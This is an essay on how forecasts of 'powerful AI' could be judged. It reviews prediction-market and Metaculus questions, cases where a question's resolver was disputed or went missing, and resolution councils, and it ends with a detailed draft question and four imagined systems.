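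Even an official statement may not settle how a question should resolve. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections. The creator of Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* proposed to resolve the market yes, but a trader objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that the model was ASL-3. The company had applied the protections without saying that the model definitely needed them. In August the market was still open, at 89%. Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research would have caused a similar argument, because the company based that conclusion partly on what it expected from future models.

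Executives can also see these markets and change how they resolve. Astral Codex Ten reports that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting five words that traders had bet he would or wouldn't say. He later described it as trolling. An AI executive could just as easily decide a market on whether a company will claim to have AGI, and would have much stronger reasons to make or avoid that claim than the market itself.

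### A wager that the disputants settle

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, and in early 2022 they published predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave at most 8%. The Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

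An existing challenge required developers to release the AI as open-source software before the contest. Yudkowsky left that condition out of the rules, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent people from recognising a real ability.

Traders still found ambiguities. In early 2025, one wanted to test a new model on the 2024 problems and count a gold-medal score if the model had never seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it entered. Christiano confirmed this in the comments and said he would now judge only by the 2025 Olympiad. Another trader worried that one of the bettors might declare himself right in spirit but wrong by the letter of the bet, leaving the market without a clear resolution.

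In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. AI Forecast Ledger counts Yudkowsky's prediction as correct. The market resolved on December 9, nearly five months after the contest. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1 (0.16/0.08).

A slightly different question would have had the opposite answer. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most cases, and problem 6 was the only one Gemini failed to solve. Both criteria looked like reasonable measures of mathematical ability in 2022, but Gemini met only the first.

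The Olympiad covers only one of the fields Amodei names, and at the level of gifted teenagers, so a gold medal is weak evidence of powerful AI. The method could be more useful than the question, because if Anthropic and a critic such as Greenblatt accepted the same text in advance, they could clear up many ambiguities themselves, as Christiano did. But either Christiano or Yudkowsky could trigger a yes, so the rule depended on the honesty of Yudkowsky, who stood to gain from one. A wager on powerful AI would be safer if a yes required both sides to agree, and a third party decided any disputes.

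### A bundle of tests

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set out the best-known question of this kind on Metaculus. It requires a single system that can do four things:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.
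2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. It must read the questions from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explores all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

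The system must also be unified, meaning it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. All four tasks are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick considered three of the tests passed, leaving only the Atari game: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the pronoun test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. But those are three different models, and the question requires one model to pass every test. The training rule is also hard to satisfy, because AI companies train their models on much of the public web, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. A resolver who applied the rule literally could disqualify nearly every leading model. The Loebner Prize also no longer exists.

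Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* referred to the Metaculus question but also required "industry experts" to agree. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that people in the industry are biased. Another bet on no because of the Metaculus requirements for Montezuma's Revenge and a unified system. The price in March 2025 was 29%.

The median on Metaculus has moved as follows:

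| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 11, 2026 | 24 months |
| October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | 24 months |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 3, 2027 | 11 to 14 months |

For a year and a half, the median Metaculus forecast for the system's arrival stayed almost exactly two years away, much as Amodei kept expecting powerful AI in one or two years. After June 2026, the median date became almost ten months earlier. The forecast was still very uncertain, with half the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

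The question could resolve yes long before powerful AI exists, since a chatbot that can do school mathematics and play Montezuma's Revenge, a game from 1984, might be no use in a laboratory. It could also resolve late. Specialised programs beat the game years ago, and AI companies have little reason to have their best models spend up to 100 hours on it under the question's exact conditions. AI Forecast Ledger still listed the question as pending in September 2026, more than a year after AI became good enough for Olympiad gold.

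Metaculus also has a more demanding question on the first "general AI system". The system must pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, score highly in academic knowledge and programming, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from parts. The median forecast was June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and November 8, 2030 in a reading taken between July and October.

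The model car requirement could delay a yes even after powerful AI exists. Amodei's system has no body and only has to control existing robots, so it could be powerful AI and still fail if none of those robots had good enough hands. But the same question may be too easy in other ways. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model could pass without being able to develop any truly new abilities. That market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI. In April 2026, its price implied a 76% chance of "too weak", though only seven people had traded.

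### Prizes and discoveries

Both lists of properties mention Nobel Prize winners, so one possible test is whether an AI wins a Nobel Prize. In November 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) was December 2045. A quarter of the probability was before April 2031 and a quarter was after 2141, with nearly 19% of the total after the end of 2199. Only 67 people had submitted forecasts.

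Those dates partly reflect how the prizes work. The science prizes go to people, so the Nobel institutions would have to change their rules or interpret them very loosely before an AI could win. Laureates also doubt that AI could earn one without major human help. Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* quotes the chemistry laureate Stefan Hell, who argues someone still has to understand when the AI is right, confirm the finding in a laboratory and make the world aware of its importance. If he is right, the people who do that may receive the prize even when the idea came from an AI. Powerful AI could therefore exist for decades before this question resolves.

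Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, predicted in a May 2026 lecture at Oxford that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system will make a discovery that "will subsequently get a Nobel Prize" (Clark 2026, published in *Import AI 458*). His prediction doesn't require the AI to receive the prize. The Guardian reported it as a prediction about the next 12 months.

Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as ending in April 2027, but nobody will be able to score Clark's prediction then. Charpentier and Doudna won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for gene-editing work they published in 2012, and that was fast for a Nobel. If a discovery from April 2027 won in 2045, the prediction would have been true all along, but until then critics could only point out that no prize had come. The prediction also couldn't be clearly shown to be false while the discoverers were alive and could still win.

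The prediction also requires much less than powerful AI. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do almost nothing else. A human team using a similarly narrow tool in 2027 could make Clark's prediction come true. The prediction would be a better test if he specified what the AI must contribute, such as proposing the central idea and planning most of the experiments.

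The lecture also includes a version of his forecast that AI will build its own successor by the end of 2028, which is much closer to Greenblatt's test for AI research.

### When the resolver disappears

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* resolves yes if someone creates and publicly announces an AGI before January 1, 2027. Its creator, the user RemNi, described AGI as a system that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". When a trader asked how RemNi would track this, RemNi promised to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means and to write a list of criteria if no good one turned up. RemNi never posted a list and later deleted their account.

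Traders had a loose description and no author to interpret it. They disagreed about whether the system had to match an average person or the best one. One noted that OpenAI's o3 would beat a 16-year-old in a mathematics contest but take much longer to finish a Pokémon game. Another suggested requiring full autonomy, including the ability to pursue long-term strategies as well as a human. Someone posted a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. An account that described itself as three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 argued the opposite, saying the copies couldn't learn from their mistakes without writing notes to themselves.

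On November 2, 2025, Manifold's moderators added a rule that they will first look at a separate market on the year in which AGI arrives. If that market rules out 2026 and every earlier year, this one resolves no automatically. Otherwise, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", so this market can resolve yes only after a second examination.

The market's price had fallen during 2025, and one trader suggested that people had realised the moderators would be "predictably more conservative" than RemNi. Another thought the excitement about o3 had worn off. In May 2026 the price was 3%. If RemNi had stayed and found the *Nature* article convincing, the market might have resolved yes with no new advance in AI. More than 20 other markets, for years up to 2048, use the same description and now have the same problem.

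A question on powerful AI would be exposed to this risk for only a year or two, but the damage could be just as serious. The rules should name a substitute resolver from the start and be detailed enough that the substitute would probably reach the same verdict.

### What the prices are worth

Even with clear rules, a low price on one of these markets is limited evidence against Anthropic's forecast. Only 11 people had traded in the *AI Singularity* group by May 2026. The market on AGI before 2027 had about 300 traders, but one of them pointed out that it makes sense to bet on no whatever one believes, because play money would matter little if AGI arrived. Traders also gain little by correcting a price that is slightly wrong. At 3%, a trader who bets on no has to tie up 97 mana for months to gain 3.

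The recent record suggests that forecasters have tended to be too cautious about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. The same ratio probably doesn't apply to longer forecasts. If it did, the 27 months between Anthropic's web post and June 2027 could become as many as 81, and powerful AI could arrive as late as the end of 2031.

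People who want a probability for powerful AI may no longer need a forecasting platform. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of topics and that their resolution criteria frustrate users. An AI forecaster can answer a question that no platform has posed, including one based on Anthropic's exact words. Its estimate would still be hard to interpret without rules on breadth, evidence and the deadline.

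## Who could judge the forecast, and a draft question

Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would "emerge" in "late 2026 or early 2027", and a system can emerge inside a company long before anyone outside can use it. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt notes that a company could keep powerful AI secret, which would delay any verdict based on public evidence. He still expects strong evidence to become public soon afterwards, because the company would release the system or something close to it, or credible information would come out in other ways. But the forecast window is only about half a year long, so even a short delay could leave the question unanswered at the deadline.

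### What outsiders can learn

The most regular source of information is the system card, in which a developer reports a new model's test results and risks. Companies usually publish a card when they release a model, so a model that only employees use may not have one. The figures can also be hard to interpret. Greenblatt cites the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic employees reported that Claude sped up their work by 20–40%. In a later card, heavy users reported a median speed-up of twofold and an average of more than threefold. The models had improved, but both cards relied on people's estimates of their own productivity.

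Independent evaluators can see material that the public can't. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft both with and without the passages it planned to remove from the public version. In a March review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also commented on the removed passages, which gave readers an outside opinion on text they couldn't read. An evaluator with this kind of access can also disagree with the company in public, as METR did in May when it concluded that Anthropic's February analysis of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion.

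Even with this access, an evaluator that checks a company's argument depends on the company for most of the facts. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that analysis relied heavily on Anthropic's internal tests, staff survey and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR also acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its methods would not stand up to a developer that tried to game the review.

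Securities filings have more legal force, because investors can sue a company over seriously misleading statements. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, became available in October 2026. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In that section, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning is about what might happen some day, so it is poor evidence of what the company's best model can do now.

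Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", or having AI improve its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors therefore have a reason to ask how close the company is to this goal, but US law doesn't require a company to announce every important internal development, and "powerful AI" has no legal definition.

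Companies rarely publish records of failed attempts, unreleased model versions, or the instructions employees gave the model. Without these records, outsiders can't tell how much of a result to credit to the AI, as in the dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery.

A government could demand them. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the United States to build the capacity to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic" for national security, using the government's own specialists and classified computers. Officials who tested a system might learn that the forecast had come true but be unable to say so publicly.

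### Who could decide

Anthropic knows its own models best. Greenblatt thinks employees of AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI had automated AI research, since the companies will try to automate it as soon as they can. He expects other kinds of work to take longer to judge, because someone first has to give the AI the background knowledge each job requires.

But Anthropic has a large financial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz puts the money it has raised at $141 billion. A claim to have built powerful AI could attract customers and investors or bring in regulators, so it isn't obvious which way the company would lean. Mowshowitz thinks that in the S-1 Anthropic plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's word would be most convincing if it went against the forecast. If the company said in July 2027 that it had no such system and knew of none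 elsewhere, few people would need more proof that the forecast had been wrong.

A rival such as OpenAI has the expertise to judge Claude but can usually test only released versions. It would also have reason to deny that Claude qualified and to claim that its own model did. An individual critic has less money at stake but may have a reputation to protect, as Greenblatt does after publishing his 6%. As with Anthropic, an admission from either would be stronger evidence than a denial.

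The general public has the least access of all, and a vote would mostly measure how people use the term.

An evaluator working inside the company could test unreleased models and read the logs, and would be the best available source of evidence. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host such evaluators even if its competitors don't. But an evaluator inside one company sees only that company, which can keep evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its AI research. METR's staff also specialise in AI, so they would need help to judge a new turbine or an experiment on cells.

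An expert panel can supply that breadth of knowledge, but it can't see inside a company by itself. The most promising arrangement is therefore a panel that decides and an embedded evaluator who gives it access to the system.

### The resolution council

Forecasters have already proposed a standing panel for AI questions. In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023), a long list of such questions. Many depend on a "resolution council" that would give its best judgement where no published source has the answer, for example on how much the Chinese government has spent on training AI. Sempere notes that the council might know no more than the forecasters do about how much risk of human extinction comes from larger training runs. It might also know no more than they do about a secret model.

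The most detailed specification is for the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, which the organisation Parallel Forecast offered as a service to any forecasting project. Parallel Forecast planned to start with at least five members and perhaps expand to 20 or more. Members would need at least a PhD student's technical training in AI and would come from different organisations and branches of the field. They would publicly pledge to answer each question on a set date. They would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and would not have to explain their votes. Their names would be public, and their verdicts would go into an open collection to guide later cases.

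One purpose of the council was to judge things that AI could do but that nobody had tried. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. By 2020 the methods existed, but if nobody had built the program, the prediction would be false on a literal reading. The council could decide whether it was more than 95% confident that someone could have built the program with the technology of 2020.

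That approach would help with powerful AI, since nobody will test a system on everything in the definition. But in Parallel Forecast, members were expected to spend about one hour screening each batch of questions and two hours settling the answers. Five AI researchers couldn't judge a system's ability in biology and engineering in that time. A majority vote without reasons would also do little to persuade the losing side.

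Metaculus has resolution councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. Each such question has a person or group named in its rules with the authority to decide it, and Metaculus may appoint a replacement if someone becomes unavailable. A named panel with substitutes would have prevented the trouble Manifold's traders had after RemNi deleted their account.

### Disagreement and late recognition

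Expert judges often disagree. Suppose each judge picks the better of two pieces of work 77% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The 77% is borrowed from the *TASTE* estimate of expert agreement. A majority vote of three judges would be right 87% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be right 92% of the time. Extra judges help less if they all trained in the same tradition and share its prejudices.

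Disagreement also pulls results towards 50%. If a system's work is really better in 70% of pairs, panels of three such judges will prefer it in only about 65%. To reach a pass mark of 70%, the system's work would have to be better in 77% of pairs. A pass mark near 50% is affected much less.

Experts can also change their minds over time. Amodei writes in his 2024 essay that many of the most important projects in biology were afterthoughts that people didn't find promising at first. He gives the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example of a researcher who lacked support. Judges in 2027 might therefore reject the best idea. Waiting 20 years would give a fairer verdict, but too late to be useful. The practical alternative is to set projects whose quality specialists can assess within months, though this leaves out some of the most original work.

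### A draft question

The question below is this text's own illustration. Neither Anthropic nor any researcher or forecasting platform has proposed it.

*Will an AI system with the four properties that Anthropic listed in March 2025 exist by June 30, 2027?*

1. Source text: The properties are those in Anthropic's March 2025 web post. The panel may consult Amodei's 2024 essay to interpret an unclear word but not to add a requirement. Later statements don't change the criteria.
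2. System: A fixed set of models and software tools counts as one system. The developer may not change it between tests.
3. Fields: Biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering count once each. Before testing starts, the panel divides each field into five branches and chooses ten projects from each branch. Each project should take a specialist team about one working week.
4. Comparison: A human team of up to three people does the same project without using AI models. Its leader has won a Nobel Prize or, in fields without one, the Fields Medal, Abel Prize, Turing Award or Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. If too few winners agree to take part, those who do may name researchers they consider their equals. An editor puts both results into the same format. Three specialists who don't know which is which each choose the better one, and the majority decides.
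5. Pass mark: The system matches the prizewinners in a field if it wins at least 22 of the 50 comparisons. It must do this in at least three of the four fields.
6. Reliability: The system gets one attempt at each project. The specialists must find at least 160 of its 200 results good enough to use.
7. Computers and equipment: On 100 tasks drawn from remote jobs, the system's success rate may be at most ten percentage points below that of ordinary workers. Through a remote connection, it must also run an unfamiliar automated laboratory, robot and manufacturing tool about as well as a trained technician, and deal with one fault in each.
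8. Human help: The system may ask up to five questions per project about what the client wants. The answers may not contain technical advice.
9. Unreleased models: These count. By the deadline, the developer gives the panel a cryptographic fingerprint of the system, a short code computed from its files. The panel asks every leading developer whether it has a candidate. A leading developer is one that has carried out a training run in the past two years at least 1% as large as the largest run up to that time.
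10. Deadline: The system must be complete by the end of June 30, 2027, Coordinated Universal Time. The panel may test it until December 31, 2027.
11. Panel: The nine members are two specialists from each field and a chair with experience of resolving forecasts. They may not work for an AI developer, own shares in one, take money from one or have published a forecast on the question. Anthropic and a prominent sceptic may each reject two candidates. The panel names substitutes in advance and publishes its votes and reasons.
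12. Result: The answer is yes if a system passes every test and at least six members confirm that the developer followed the rules. It is undecided if a system passes but fewer than six members confirm this. It is also undecided if at least six conclude, from evidence other than the developer's claims, that an untested system probably qualifies. Otherwise, the answer is no. Until June 30, 2029, the panel may change an answer to yes if a developer submits a system that matches a fingerprint from before the deadline and passes.

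The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the system, but it changes if anyone alters a file, so the panel can later confirm that the version it is testing existed at the deadline. The definition of a leading developer comes from *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023), which warns that the definition requires good data on the largest training runs.

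The pass mark is below half because Anthropic wrote "matching or exceeding". A system exactly as good as the prizewinners' teams in all four fields would meet the draft's standard of 22 wins in at least three fields about 88% of the time. If the pass mark were more than half of the comparisons, the same system would pass only about 23% of the time. A weaker system with a 40% chance of winning each comparison would meet the draft's standard about 11% of the time.

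The default answer is no because Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically resolve only as yes or not at all. If the question were left undecided when there was no candidate, Anthropic could avoid a miss by submitting nothing. Metaculus calls a result "ambiguous" when nobody can tell what happened, and "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them. An undecided answer here would be ambiguous, and nobody's forecast would receive a score.

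The human side of the test would take up to 600 weeks of work, or about 13 person-years. At $10,000 a week, it would cost $6 million. That is a tiny fraction of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand, though someone other than Anthropic should pay. Persuading enough prizewinners to give up a week would probably be harder than paying them.

The draft also simplifies the text. It changes "most disciplines" to three out of four, which leaves out physics, medicine and economics. The panel chooses the projects, so a system with poor research judgement could still pass. Amodei notes that experiments on animals can take months, so the biology projects would have to rely on existing data and quick experiments.

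### Four imagined systems

Each system below passes every test its description doesn't mention. The last two columns show how changing one rule would change the answer.

| Imagined system | Answer under the draft | Changed rule | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb at mathematics, weak at writing | Yes | It must win more than half of the comparisons in a field | No |
| Excellent, but too costly to copy | Yes | The 2024 numbers for copies and speed apply | No |
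| Kept secret, with no fingerprint | No, or undecided if good evidence leaks out | The panel may answer yes on indirect evidence | Possibly yes |
| Succeeds only with expert guidance | No | Experts may give technical feedback | Yes |

The first system wins 95% of comparisons in mathematics, 75% in computer science, 46% in biology and 35% in engineering, and its novels are dull. It passes because the pass mark is lower than Amodei's "smarter than", so 46% counts as a match in biology. Under Amodei's wording, it would lead in only two fields and fail. The 2025 fields also leave out writing, although Amodei's text asks for extremely good novels. If the panel added writing as a fifth field and kept the same pass mark, the system would still pass, because it would match the prizewinners in three of five. Adding writing would also be awkward in practice, since no prizewinning novelist can write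 a comparable book in a week.

The second system wins 60% of comparisons in every field, but each project costs $100,000 in computing, and the hardware that trained it can run only 300 copies. Testing it on all 200 projects would cost $20 million. Under the draft, the answer is still yes, because the 2025 list has no requirement for number of copies, speed or cost. This is where the draft differs most from what Amodei described.

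A second question could cover the missing requirements by asking whether the training hardware can run at least two million copies at ten times human speed. The panel could calculate the answer from the developer's records. Sempere favours asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept, and mentions that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Asking more questions costs more and is somewhat tedious for forecasters, but two would be better than one here because a yes to the first and a no to the second would describe this system accurately.

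The third system is finished in May 2027, and its developer uses it only internally. If the developer deposits a fingerprint and gives the panel access, the answer is yes. If it does neither and an embedded evaluator provides convincing evidence, the answer is undecided. If nobody outside the company knows about the system, the answer is no, which is wrong because powerful AI has still emerged. The answer therefore depends on whether the developer cooperates as well as on whether powerful AI exists. A panel that could answer yes on indirect evidence, such as a sudden run of discoveries from one company, would stay closer to Anthropic's wording, but it would have to guess at the system's breadth and at how much people had helped. If Greenblatt is right that strong evidence would soon become public, most people would learn fairly quickly that the answer was wrong, but the panel could correct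 it only if the developer had deposited a fingerprint in time.

The fourth system wins 60% of comparisons when a specialist comments on its work every day and 30% when it works alone. It fails because the draft bans technical advice. This ban is stricter than the 2025 text, in which Anthropic wrote that powerful AI would seek "clarification and feedback when needed", since a good manager's feedback to an employee is often technical. Amodei's 2024 version mentions only clarification, so the draft is closer to that version on this point than to the 2025 text it is based on. Without the ban, the panel couldn't separate the system's ability from the specialist's. The same problem makes it hard to say what Claude contributed to the Riemann proof. A fairer rule might give the human team and the system the same adviser for the same two hours, and let each decide when to ask.
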